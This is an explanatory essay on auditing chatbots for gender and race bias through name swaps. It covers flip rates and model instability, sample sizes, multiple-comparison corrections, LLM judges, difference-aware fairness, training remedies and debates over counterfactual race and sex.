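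The method finds bias where researchers expect it. Yang and colleagues asked two Qwen models whether 4,472 short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Changing a man's biography into a woman's cut the odds of "professor" by about 40%. The models were usually so confident that this rarely changed the answer. The larger model's answer flipped only 0.7 percentage points more often than it did after a paraphrase.

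### Why the flip rate can hide a real effect

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured how often a model's answers flip when the prompt stays the same. They ran 16 invented emergency cases ten times each through a model that chose a patient's urgency, tests, drugs and follow-up. Pairs of runs disagreed 8.7 per cent of the time. The rate was 2.2 per cent for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9 per cent for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the researchers had given the model no criteria. Across six models, the average rate ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 per cent, and neither a model's size nor its maker predicted its rate.

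They also worked out how this self-disagreement relates to the flip rate in a swap test. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the probabilities of some action under the two values of the attribute. Two reruns of the same prompt disagree with probability $f = 2p(1-p)$. If the auditor draws one reply under each value, the probability $d$ that they differ is

$$d = \tfrac12(f_0 + f_1) + (p_1 - p_0)^2$$

The attribute's effect is easy to overlook because only its square is added to the rate at which replies differ. Ashley's chance of cautious advice is 55 per cent and Anthony's is 40 per cent. Two replies to Ashley differ 49.5 per cent of the time and two replies to Anthony 48 per cent, an average of 48.75 per cent. The square of the 15-point gap between them adds 2.25 points, so a reply to Ashley and a reply to Anthony differ 51 per cent of the time. An auditor who compared 51 per cent with 48.75 per cent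 might well conclude that the name had no effect, although it raised Ashley's chance of cautious advice by 15 points.

Bellibatlu and colleagues warn that a flip rate within the range of the model's self-disagreement is not evidence of fairness. An auditor needs repeated replies under each value of the attribute to find its effect in a single case. Across many cases, one reply per value in each case is enough if the auditor counts the flips in each direction, because instability alone should produce about equal numbers both ways.

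### An audit of emergency triage

*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), an audit of how models rate the urgency of hospital patients, shows why direction matters. The researchers took symptoms, vital signs and medications from real emergency records in Boston and added invented first names. They made 9,346 pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's gender and name, keeping each name typical of the patient's race. Five models rated every case on a scale from 1, the most urgent, to 5, with the temperature set to zero to remove random draws.

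The table's middle column gives the flip rate after the researchers removed the name, gender and age from both members of a pair. The last column gives the number of flips in which the woman got the less urgent rating, divided by the number in which the man did.

| Model | Flip rate, name and gender swapped | Flip rate, name, gender and age removed | Flips against women per flip against men, after the swap |
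|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |

Young and Matthews had decided in advance to attribute flip rates below 5 per cent to chance, and all five models exceeded that rate after the swap. To check the threshold, they ran 500 unchanged cases through Gemini twice. Only two of the 499 usable pairs (0.4 per cent) differed.

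They did this for only one model, but the middle column is an indirect check on the others. The texts in each pair differed only in name and gender, so removing both should leave two identical texts. DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron still rated them differently in 11.9, 13.5 and 63.5 per cent of pairs, respectively. Young and Matthews present these figures as a test of whether hiding a patient's identity reduces bias. The figures also roughly measure how often each model disagrees with itself when the prompt omits the patient's age. By that measure, a 5 per cent threshold was far too low for three of the five models.

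DeepSeek's flip rate is almost the same with and without the gender difference, but after the swap about 765 flips went against women and about 355 against men, a gap far too large to be chance. With the identifying details removed, the ratio of flips against women to flips against men was 1.00. For chest pain, 91 flips went against women and 10 against men. If instability alone would have produced equal numbers each way, about 81 of those 91 were due to the swap, though the audit can't identify which ones.

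The researchers then changed only the gender or only the name. When they changed only the name, the new one suggested the same gender and race (Keisha became Aaliyah, for example), so this change works as a baseline edit.

| Edit | Gemini, flip rate | Gemini, ratio | DeepSeek, flip rate | DeepSeek, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name and gender | 11.7% | 1.34 | 12.0% | 2.15 |
| Gender only | 19.2% | 1.00 | 11.0% | 1.57 |
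| Name only | 18.5% | 0.82 | 9.9% | 1.02 |

For both models, changing the gender caused only about one percentage point more flips than changing to a similar name. In DeepSeek, the flips from changing the gender mostly went against women, while the flips from changing the name went equally in both directions. This is good evidence that gender itself affected DeepSeek's ratings.

Gemini's results are harder to interpret, because each single change flipped more answers than making both changes together. Young and Matthews suggest that a name that fits the patient's gender makes the model's ratings more stable. But they ran Gemini's single-change tests through a different online service from the main test. If they compared the new ratings with the main test's original ratings, the change of service may have caused many of the flips. The 0.4 per cent control can't rule this out, since both of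 its runs used the same service.

### How many replies does one user's case need?

In a prompt-level test, all the evidence comes from one prompt, so the auditor needs many replies to it. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the true rates of cautious advice under the two names. The number of replies needed under each name is approximately

$$n = 2.80^2 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The constant, 7.84, is the square of the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. The first number is the cut-off for a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, and the second gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 30 and 25 per cent, the numerator of the fraction is $0.21 + 0.1875 = 0.3975$ and the denominator is $0.05^2 = 0.0025$. The fraction is therefore 159, and multiplying it by the constant gives about 1,250.

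| Cautious advice, Ashley | Cautious advice, Anthony | Replies needed under each name |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 5% | 11 |
| 55% | 40% | 170 |
| 30% | 25% | 1,250 |
| 30% | 29% | 32,600 |

The formula is unreliable for very small samples, and an exact test of 52 against 5 per cent would need about 16 replies rather than 11. A computer can collect either number of replies in minutes, so an auditor can quickly check for a very large effect. A difference of one percentage point is hardly worth pursuing for a single user.

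These numbers can be calculated only after somebody has sorted the replies into cautious and bold. *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024) describes a test that works on the text itself. The auditor draws the same number of replies to the original and edited prompts and converts each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The auditor measures how far apart the two sets are, then repeatedly shuffles replies between them to see how often a gap that large arises by chance. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) extends the method to report the size of the shift as well as its p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the edit had no effect. The test works for any edit, so a significant result for Anthony's name shows that the edit affected the replies, but it doesn't show that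 gender was the reason.

The auditor therefore also needs several baseline edits of Ashley's prompt, because a single paraphrase might happen to have an unusually large or small effect. Yang and colleagues suggest comparing the edit under study with a distribution of acceptable edits. If the name change were no different from 19 baseline edits, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of producing the largest shift. The audit needs about 26,000 replies, with 1,250 for each of the 20 edited prompts and the original.

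### Searching thousands of users for a flagged case

An auditor who starts from Ashley's complaint has one user to test, but a regulator who searches a company's records for victims of bias has thousands, and some will look like victims by chance. If names had no effect on any of 10,000 users, a test at the 5 per cent level would still flag about 500 of them.

Most flags can be false even when some users are affected. Suppose names matter for 100 of the 10,000 users, and the test has an 80 per cent chance of finding each of them. It will correctly flag about 80 users and wrongly flag about 495 of the other 9,900, so a flagged user has only about a 14 per cent chance of being affected.

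The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false flag below 5 per cent. With 10,000 users, the threshold becomes 0.000005, and detecting a difference between rates of 30 and 25 per cent takes about 4,650 replies under each name. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It applies the Bonferroni threshold to the smallest p-value, divides the 5 per cent by one fewer for each p-value after that, in ascending order, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

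The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false flags. The auditor ranks all $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05$$

and flags the users up to that rank. On average, no more than 5 per cent of flags should then be false. That is a sensible way to choose whom to investigate, but a user who only just made the list has a weaker case than one near the top.

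An auditor can also draw fresh replies for every flagged user. These should replace the first batch, not add to it, because a search picks out users whose early results exaggerated the difference by luck. If a user complains, as Ashley did, the auditor did not find her by searching and doesn't need to correct for the other users. But if the auditor checks 20 unrelated features of her replies, such as length, warmth and optimism, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will differ significantly even if the name has no effect.

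Correcting for multiple comparisons also makes real effects harder to find, so a negative result needs an estimate of what the test could have missed. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 17 models in 24 configurations and found that none of 1,386 comparisons between patient groups survived the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. Some could not have survived it, because in the part of the study with only six medical cases the smallest possible p-value was 2/64, or 0.031, which was too large after correction for seven patient groups. The evidence for the negative result therefore comes mostly from the other set of 50 cases.

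An equivalence test is more informative than a failure to find a difference. The auditor chooses a margin in advance and concludes that the effect is negligible only if the whole confidence interval lies inside it. In the pain study, every difference in rated pain was within one point on a scale from 0 to 10. For prescriptions of strong opioids, the researchers' first set of tests couldn't exclude differences of about 20 percentage points. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) reports a closer result from an audit in which none of 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction. Earlier work had estimated an advantage in ratings of 0.090 points. The audit estimated it at 0.047, and the equivalence test could exclude only values above 0.084.

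For Ashley, an auditor might want to show that the name changed her chance of getting cautious advice by less than 5 points. If the true rate is 30 per cent under both names, the auditor needs about 1,440 replies under each name to have an 80 per cent chance of showing this. That is slightly more replies than it takes to detect a 5-point effect.

### Does "no more than a paraphrase" mean "no discrimination"?

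When a gender swap changes a model's answers no more often than a paraphrase does, Yang and colleagues conclude that the effect of gender is indistinguishable from the baseline, which doesn't mean that gender has no effect. The stronger conclusion, that the model doesn't discriminate, is somewhat plausible as a claim about the model in general. The evidence that the small DeepSeek-R1 model reacts to gender was barely stronger than the evidence that it reacts to the word "somewhat", and nobody would say that it discriminates against that word.

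A model's general instability is much weaker evidence against an effect of the attribute for one user than across many users. Suppose an examiner takes a point off a candidate's paper because she is a woman, and she fails by that point. One more correct answer would also have let her pass, but she still failed because of her sex. Similarly, if the model's answer to a patient changes every time "woman" becomes "man", the word made a difference in her case, even if rewording a symptom would have made the same difference. In law, more than one cause of the same outcome can meet the but-for test. Unstable answers are often close calls, which a small bias is enough to decide.

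The example assumes, however, that the examiner acted on the candidate's sex. A model may react to the word instead. If it denies treatment to a "woman" but approves it for a "man" and a "female patient", it is hard to argue that it denied treatment because the patient was a woman. Yet she wrote "woman", and a man in her place would have written "man" and been approved. The model treated her worse because of a word for her gender, without treating women worse in general.

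An auditor can often tell an effect of gender from general instability by testing several cues for each gender, such as names. Suppose changing Ashley's name to "Anthony" shifts her chance of cautious advice by 15 points, but paraphrasing her question can also shift it by up to 15 points in either direction. The auditor then tries five women's names and five men's. If every woman's name produces more cautious advice than every man's, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 252. Gender would then be a much better explanation than instability, even though its effect is no larger than a paraphrase's. This assumes that the two sets of names don't also differ in something else, such as age or class. If the results don't differ consistently by gender, the evidence that Ashley's gender mattered is weak, even though switching to "Anthony" changed the advice.

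Gourabathina and colleagues compare models with doctors instead. The five models they tested lost accuracy even where most doctors' advice stayed the same after an edit, while the doctors' average accuracy rose by 0.8 percentage points. A model that changes its advice after any rewording could pass Yang and colleagues' test but fail this one. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than the doctors on the original cases, but its accuracy fell by 10 points when patients described their symptoms more colourfully, a larger drop than when their gender changed. A patient who got worse advice because of colourful wording could fairly complain about the model, but not about sex discrimination.

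## When does a difference between two replies count as unfair?

An auditor can compare rates of cautious advice only after deciding what makes a reply cautious and why caution matters more than other features, such as length. Two replies to the same prompt nearly always differ in wording, even when the name in the prompt stays the same. Researchers use several rules to decide which differences matter, and the same pair of replies can count as fair under one rule and unfair under another.

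### Similarity of meaning

CAFFE, the testing framework in *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, converts each reply into a list of numbers and measures how closely the two lists match. A common measure is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

Identical lists score 1. The tester chooses a threshold, and any pair that scores below it fails. CAFFE's developers used 0.9 because fairness researchers commonly accept deviations of up to 0.1 from perfect equality.

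In a simple version, each number counts how often one word appears. Suppose the chatbot tells Anthony, "You should ask for a promotion this year", and tells Ashley, "You should not ask for a promotion this year." The replies share eight words, so their similarity is $8/(\sqrt{8}\times\sqrt{9})$, or 0.94, and the pair passes. If Ashley's reply is "Now would be a good time to request a promotion", she gets the same advice as Anthony, but the similarity falls to 0.31 and the pair fails. More advanced methods account for synonyms, but a score for overall resemblance can still be high when the replies differ by one decisive word.

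Whether a pair of replies counts as unfair depends largely on the method used to compare them. CAFFE tested GPT-4o mini on 10,858 pairs of prompts. With latent semantic analysis, which relies on which words tend to occur together, 75 per cent of the pairs failed. With BERT, a neural network that converts text into numbers, at most 6.3 per cent did. CAFFE uses latent semantic analysis by default, largely because it flagged the most pairs. But nobody had independently judged which pairs were unfair, so the higher count could just mean more false alarms. The failure rates also don't account for how much two replies to the same prompt would differ.

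Some of CAFFE's prompts call for different answers. One is about how emotional sensitivity affects the lives of gay men, and its counterpart is about how it affects the lives of straight men. The developers acknowledge that not every difference in meaning is unfair, and they leave the final decision to a human tester.

### Tone and hedging

Ashley's complaint is about tone, which *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* measures directly. The researchers wrote 30 career questions and made eight versions of each by putting a statement such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional" before it. The statements covered every combination of younger or older, male or female, and US-born or immigrant. GPT-4 and LLaMA-3.1-70B gave one reply to each version, in a fixed format of about 120 to 150 words. Neither model refused any request. Software scored the sentiment of each reply and counted polite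 expressions, negative expressions, and hedging words such as "might" and "could".

GPT-4 hedged more with younger US-born men than with older US-born women (p = 0.012). The study defines its measure as hedging words per 100 words, but the reported averages all match multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests they are hedging words per reply. If so, the 30 replies to the men contained 22 hedging words in total, and the 30 replies to the women contained 12.

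That comparison changes age and gender together. Among people of the same age group and birthplace, GPT-4 hedged slightly less with women than with men in three of the four comparisons, the opposite of what Ashley suspects. LLaMA's clearest difference was in sentiment, which averaged 0.55 for older immigrant women and 0.75 for younger immigrant men on a scale from −1 to 1 (p = 0.047).

This evidence is weak. With 28 pairs of identities, four measures and two models, the researchers ran 224 comparisons, and about 11 would have p-values below 0.05 by chance. They didn't correct for this, and they describe the results as exploratory. Even correcting for only the 28 comparisons of GPT-4's hedging would lower the threshold to 0.0018.

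Word counts also can't show whether a hedge is timid or accurate. "A promotion could take a year," for example, may be true. To measure encouragement, an auditor would do better to check whether the reply recommends acting.

### Quality, stereotypes and equal behaviour

Eloundou and colleagues tested quality by having GPT-4o rate each reply from 1 to 5 on nine criteria, including accuracy, completeness and tone. Across 100,000 prompts, average ratings for men and women differed by less than 0.1 per cent. These ratings can catch a wrong or careless answer. But because GPT-4o rates each reply separately, they can miss two competent replies that give users different advice, such as telling Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor. The harmful-stereotype rule would flag that pair, though it can overlook a bad answer that fits no stereotype.

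Demir and colleagues use a broader rule, which requires replies to match in everything that matters, from recommendations to tone. In their evaluation, language-model judges score each reply from 0 to 4 on four questions:

- Would the substance stay the same if the person belonged to the other group?
- Does the reply assume the same ability and independence?
- Are its warmth, formality, directness and hedging the same?
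- Does it avoid irrelevant comments about the person's race or gender?

A different pronoun shouldn't count as a difference under this rule. When Demir and colleagues compare replies during training, a program first swaps the gendered words, so that "She can call her doctor tomorrow" becomes "He can call his doctor tomorrow." It uses neighbouring words to resolve ambiguous pronouns, and it leaves quotations and phrases such as "Black Friday" alone. It doesn't change names or subtler cues. An auditor could use the same step before comparing replies to Ashley and Anthony, but would have to remove the names separately.

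### One pair of replies under several rules

Eloundou and colleagues present two replies to a request to explain RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training chatbots). A user named Jun got an explanation of the training method, while a user named Brady was told that the letters stood for "right lower hemi-flatus", the passage of gas from the lower right abdomen.

| Rule | Verdict | Reason |
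|---|---|---|
| Similarity of meaning | Fail | The replies are about different subjects |
| Hedging | Pass | Both give their definition with confidence |
| Quality | Fail | Brady's answer is wrong |
| Harmful stereotype, GPT-4o as judge | Fail | Rating of 1.00 |
| Harmful stereotype, human raters | Pass | Average rating of −0.07 |
| Equal behaviour | Fail | The information differs completely |

The two stereotype ratings come from the study, on a scale where 1 means a harmful stereotype and −1 means the reverse stereotype. The other verdicts come from reading the replies. GPT-4o may have linked the technical answer to Jun's Asian-sounding name, while most people apparently saw only a mistake. Brady could fairly complain about that mistake even if no stereotype was involved. Testing whether his name caused it would take repeated runs.

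### How far can an auditor trust a language-model judge?

Eloundou and colleagues first told their judge which group had received each reply, and it labelled almost any difference as a harmful stereotype. When they swapped the groups, it often labelled the same pair harmful again, although the two verdicts contradicted each other. They reduced this problem by hiding the groups from the judge in the final test. They also showed it each pair in both orders, in case it favoured the first reply.

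The researchers then compared the judge's ratings with human ratings, using roughly 50 pairs of replies for each type of comparison and 40 human ratings per pair. For gender stereotypes, the correlation between the judge's ratings and the average human rating was 0.86. For race, it was 0.75 for comparisons of Asian and white names, 0.67 for Black and white names, and 0.34 for Hispanic and white names. Another model, Llama 3.1 405B, reached 0.69 on the Hispanic comparison, so the choice of judge may matter a lot for that comparison, although the sample had only 43 pairs. The researchers chose many extreme pairs on purpose, so the correlations would probably be lower for ordinary chats.

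Even when the judge's ratings correlate highly with people's, the judge can also make serious errors in single cases. Two users, Kimberly and James, asked for a short biography of a book lover and received very similar texts with different pronouns. The judge rated the pair 0.94 for harmful stereotyping, while people gave it 0.10. The correlation was only 0.48 for which of two replies used simpler language, which weakens the earlier finding that women got slightly simpler replies.

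Judges can also confuse discussing a bias with showing one. Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, deal with this by having the judge give separate scores for bias ($B$), for the relevance of the attribute to the question ($R$) and for open acknowledgement of the bias ($A$), each from 1 to 5. If the model refuses nobody, the combined score is

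$$B\left(1-\frac{R}{5}\right)\left(1-\frac{A}{5}\right)$$

When relevance and acknowledgement are minimal, strong bias gets a score of $5 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 3.2$. If the attribute is highly relevant, with $R = 4$, the score falls to 0.8. The judge sees three replies for each attribute value, which reduces the effect of chance. Staab and colleagues report that the judge's ratings correlated well with those of 47 people, and that using Claude 4 Sonnet instead of GPT-5 mini as the judge for the questions about sex changed the scores only slightly.

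One example shows the kind of difference that a similarity score might miss. A company founder asked Grok-4 to draft an email proposing a fair split of shares among three founders. The version for a man proposed 40 per cent and final decision-making authority for him, while the version for a woman proposed equal shares and gave her a role in team building and investor relations.

Even several judges may not be enough to settle an individual case. Demir and colleagues used three, which gave identical scores 65 to 81 per cent of the time, depending on the data and the rubric. Their average kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was only 0.26 to 0.39. Kappa was low partly because most replies scored near the top of the scale, which makes chance agreement more likely. Averaging over many prompts reduces random errors, but an individual audit has only one prompt.

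For Ashley, the auditor can instead average over many replies to her prompt and give the judge a narrower task. The judge reads one reply at a time, with the name removed, and decides whether the advice is cautious. Suppose it misclassifies 10 per cent of the cautious replies and 10 per cent of the others. If the true rates of cautious advice for the two names were 55 and 40 per cent, the measured rates would be 54 and 42 per cent, a gap of 12 points instead of 15. Such errors shrink a real difference but can't create one, provided the judge is equally accurate for both names. That condition may fail if a reply still reveals the user's gender.

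### When different replies are right

A correct answer sometimes has to distinguish between groups. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan et al., 2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 reward models for treating groups the same. A model trained to do well on those 32 could wrongly say that the US military draft applies equally to men and women. Similarly, a clothing shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for an employee's hijab but not for a baseball cap.

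Wang and colleagues built a test with 16,000 questions, half of which call for different treatment and half for equal treatment. They score models both on recognising differences and on not inventing them. They found that common methods for reducing bias can make models worse at recognising real differences.

One test separates questions of fact from questions of value. Which occupations employ few Black workers is a question of fact, but whether employers should make a special effort to recruit them depends on one's values. An auditor who uses a rule that depends on values should state those values so that others can dispute them.

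Demir and colleagues sort their pairs of prompts in a similar way. A request for cooking instructions should get the same answer whatever the user's race, while a request for notable female filmmakers needs different names from a request for male ones. For advice before a blind date, either a tailored or a neutral answer is acceptable. Of 2,582 pairs, they classed 1,737 as needing the same answer, 379 as needing different answers and 466 as allowing either. Even among the 1,144 pairs from a health benchmark, only 87 needed different answers. A language model assigned these labels, following a policy written with domain experts, so the figures depend on that policy's criteria for when sex or race matters.

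### Should a chatbot guess what a user wants from a name?

Different replies are easiest to justify when the user has stated the attribute and it affects the answer, as when a user says she is a woman and asks which cancer screening she needs. They are harder to justify when a chatbot infers the attribute from a name. Eloundou and colleagues note that personalisation might make replies more useful on average, but that names don't reliably reveal a person's race or gender, let alone what that person wants.

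One example is the question "RRSO is what". The reply to Stephanie explained an operation that removes the ovaries and fallopian tubes to reduce the risk of cancer. The reply to Robert listed other possible meanings, such as a radiation safety officer, and left out the operation. Human raters mostly saw a harmful stereotype, with an average rating of 0.62. A woman may be more likely to be asking about the operation, which is an argument for personalising the reply, but Robert may be asking because a doctor has recommended it to his wife. A single reply that gave the operation first and the other meanings after it would have served both users.

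Restaurant recommendations raise the same problem. A user named Quynh got a suggestion for Asian fusion food in San Francisco, while Anne got one for upscale American food. If 30 per cent of people with Vietnamese names want Asian food, compared with 20 per cent of other users, the name is informative, but a chatbot that recommends Asian food because of it will be wrong for 70 per cent of users with Vietnamese names. Unless the user has asked for a particular cuisine, such as Vietnamese, the chatbot could ask what they like or offer a mixture.

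A developer might defend cautious career advice for women by arguing that some employers react badly to assertive women. If that is true and relevant, the chatbot can explain the risk and let Ashley decide. If it gives her a more cautious plan without telling her why, she can't know about the assumption behind it or question it.

### Training a model to give equal replies

Ordinary training can increase unjustified differences. Demir and colleagues tested a reward model, the program that scores replies during training, by giving it identical replies to paired prompts. In 69 per cent of comparisons, it scored the reply higher when the prompt mentioned a white person than when it mentioned a Black person. For men over women, the figure was 74 per cent. A preference that raises every reply's score by the same amount has no effect on the training method they used, which compares only replies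 to the same prompt. But the reward model also gave higher scores to replies written for the group named in the prompt, so the chatbot learned to tailor its answers to that group.

Their most successful remedy compares both sets of replies under the same prompt. Let $x$ be the prompt mentioning a woman, $y$ a reply to it, $y'$ a reply to the matching prompt about a man, $\tau$ the program that swaps gendered words, and $r$ the reward. Training penalises the square of

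$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}[r(x,\tau(y'))]$$

and of the corresponding difference under the man's prompt. A small model trained this way received the highest fairness scores from the judges, while its general quality was about the same as after ordinary training. All the remedies slowed the growth of bias, but none stopped it. When the researchers added prompts for which race or gender mattered, the gap in yes-or-no decisions ended up as large as under ordinary training.

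Other methods leave the model as it is and change how people use it. Cotta and Maddison (2025), in *Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models*, show that adding versions of the input with the attribute changed, a standard approach, doesn't guarantee fairness to individuals. They propose a prompting method based on an explicit causal definition of the bias it should remove. In artificial and real-world tests, their method reduced bias more consistently than telling a model to be fair.

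Equal replies can still be bad. Before testing their remedies, Demir and colleagues further trained an existing model on conversations that never mentioned people. The resulting model treated the groups alike but was unhelpful to all of them. Eloundou and colleagues similarly note that a chatbot that never answers has no name bias. If Ashley gets bold advice 45 per cent of the time and Anthony 60 per cent, a developer can close the gap by raising her rate to 60 or lowering his to 45. An audit that reports only the gap would show the same improvement either way, although Ashley gains nothing if Anthony's rate is lowered.

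## Does it make sense to imagine the same person with a different race or gender?

An auditor can replace "Ashley" with "Anthony" in a chatbot's memory in a few seconds, but it is much harder to say whether the result shows what the chatbot would have told Ashley if she had been a man. Some statisticians, philosophers and legal scholars doubt that such questions have answers. Most of them wrote about employers, police officers and prosecutors, and mainly about race, though several apply the same arguments to sex.

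### Can race be a cause if nobody can change it?

Statisticians commonly define the effect of a treatment on a person $u$ as

$$Y_t(u) - Y_c(u)$$

where $Y_t(u)$ is the outcome if that person gets the treatment and $Y_c(u)$ is the outcome if the same person doesn't. A patient could take a drug or not take it, so both terms make sense. In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland argued that race doesn't fit this definition. Nobody could expose the same person to two races, and anything that did change the attribute would turn the person into a different unit. Holland and a fellow statistician, Donald Rubin, are known for the slogan "No causation without manipulation".

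Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, explains that timing adds to the difficulty. A drug trial can treat a patient without changing the patient's past, but race has affected a person's schooling, income and manner of speaking since birth, so it is hard to imagine changing someone's race at 23 without also changing the previous 23 years. Kohler-Hausmann compares this to asking how many people would have used the Washington metro on 20 January 2017 if Hillary Clinton had taken office that day. Clinton's inauguration would have required a different election, and perhaps different news in the weeks before it, so the question can't be about the inauguration alone.

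We can reason about an experiment that we can't run in practice, as long as it's clear what the experiment would change. Researchers aren't allowed to force people to smoke, but everyone understands what such an experiment would involve, and we can use other evidence to work out how it would turn out. This reasoning doesn't carry over easily to race, because people disagree about what changing a person's race would mean.

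Greiner and Rubin (2011) have a better reply, which Kohler-Hausmann sets out in detail. They treat the decision-maker as the unit and the race that the decision-maker perceives as the treatment. An employer could read the same résumé with either Emily's or Lakisha's name on it, so both outcomes make sense again. The timing problem also becomes manageable, because everything that happened before the employer saw the name, including the applicant's education, now comes before the treatment, and the researcher can hold it fixed.

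Researchers need to take more care when controlling for anything the decision-maker does or records afterwards. For example, a police officer who stops a driver might write that the driver made furtive movements. If the driver's race influenced that note, a researcher who compares only drivers with the same note removes part of the effect of race they are trying to measure. The same problem arises when a researcher holds fixed a chatbot's earlier replies to Ashley, if the chatbot had her name from the start.

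This approach deliberately excludes the effects of earlier injustice. If a school rejected a job applicant because of her race and her qualifications are weaker as a result, the employer's treatment of those qualifications doesn't count as an effect of race. That seems right when the question is what this employer did, but it leaves out much of what people mean when they say race affects someone's chances.

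Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, agrees that the test should concern how others respond to a person, but objects to replacing race with the perception of race. An employer's perception of an applicant today can't explain why the applicant was denied training ten years ago, so a causal model that covers both the training and the hiring still needs race itself. Researchers can also find discrimination in callbacks without knowing how many people sat on the hiring committee or when each of them noticed the applicant's name.

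A chatbot can also get a user's gender wrong. If it takes a man called Ashley for a woman and gives him timid advice as a result, people may disagree about whether he has suffered the same wrong as a woman would have. Perceived gender is still the right thing to vary if the aim is only to find out what the chatbot responded to.

### Does race consist of the traits that a test holds fixed?

In a 1984 sketch on the American television programme *Saturday Night Live*, the Black comedian Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up and goes about New York as a white man. A shopkeeper gives him a free newspaper, and a bank lends him $50,000 without collateral or identification. Kohler-Hausmann uses the sketch to show that changing the signs of race is easy, and argues that the deeper problem is assuming that race is a single trait that a researcher could switch while leaving the rest of the person unchanged.

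Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, develop this objection with a well-known case about sex. In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44 per cent of the men who applied to its graduate programmes and 35 per cent of the women. The gap disappeared within departments, because women applied more often to departments with many applicants per place. Pearl describes the process with two equations:

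$$D = f(S), \qquad A = g(S, D)$$

Sex, $S$, influences the choice of department, $D$, and both may influence admission, $A$. To isolate the direct effect of sex in the mathematics department, a researcher imagines sending every applicant to mathematics, which replaces the first equation with a fixed value. The researcher then sets the sex on every application to male, then to female, and uses $g$ to compare the admission rates.

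The calculation relies on modularity, the requirement that each equation describes a separate mechanism that someone could change without changing the others. For example, sending everyone to mathematics must not change $g$. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that this holds for sex. They argue that part of what it means to be a woman in our society is that people expect women to be less suited to mathematics and steer them away from it. If as many women as men applied to mathematics, the word "female" on a form would mean something different to an admissions committee, so $g$ might change too.

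Their argument depends on the difference between causing something and constituting it. A thrown rock causes a window to break, and the throw comes before the break. August is by definition part of summer in the Northern Hemisphere, not a cause of it.

They give Catholicism as a clearer social example. Suppose a researcher draws a diagram in which being Catholic causes people to attend Sunday Mass, and then imagines all Catholics attending a Saturday service at a synagogue instead. Under modularity, the category "Catholic" would keep its present meaning and all its other effects. That is hard to believe, because the Mass is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, even though one person can stop attending Mass and remain a Catholic.

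Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also argue for this view of sex and race with an example. Suppose an admissions officer rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. The rejections are unfair, but they don't raise the same concern as rejecting women, because earlobes have no wider significance in people's lives. If society began steering people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, rejecting them would start to look like discrimination in the familiar sense. A model that represents sex as only a physical trait therefore leaves out what makes sex discrimination a distinctive wrong.

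Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, who disagree with the conclusion, state the argument in four steps. In slightly simpler words:

1. A person suffers direct racial discrimination only if her race causes others to treat her worse.
2. A causal model can include race as a cause only if race is modular, so that someone could in principle change it alone.
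3. Race is socially constructed out of other traits in the model, so nobody could change it alone.
4. Therefore causal models can't represent racial discrimination.

A critic can reject the third step by adopting a thin view, on which race depends only on appearance and ancestry. A name or a university would then be associated with race without being part of it. Thicker views include more. The philosopher Charles Mills, for example, listed seven criteria that people use to identify someone's race, including culture, experience and how the person identifies. Mossé and colleagues point out that a thin view has trouble with people who pass as another race, since their ancestry stays the same while the race others assign to them changes.

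Even on a thick view, the argument works better against some imagined changes than others. Having equal numbers of men and women in every mathematics department would probably change what sex means to an admissions committee, but changing the sex on one application wouldn't. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that such individual changes are possible, but reply that causal models are supposed to describe how things work in general. An individual audit has a more modest aim, because it concerns one chatbot and one prompt.

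Kohler-Hausmann doesn't conclude that swapping names on résumés is pointless. When employers call Emily and ignore Lakisha, most people recognise discrimination, but according to Kohler-Hausmann they do so because they already believe that applicants with those résumés deserve the same response. The experiment hasn't isolated race from everything else. In another example, a man and a woman with the same résumé go to job interviews in identical skirts, and employers prefer the woman. A skirt has a different social meaning on a man than on a woman. Whether the employers discriminated depends on what people may fairly expect men and women to wear at work, and the experiment can't settle that.

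### Can a test change one part of race, or only a signal of it?

Sen and Wasow (2016) accept that race has many parts and compare it to a bundle of sticks. A researcher can't change the whole bundle but can change one stick, such as a name, a dialect or a neighbourhood. Chatbot auditors already do this when they test several cues and report each result separately.

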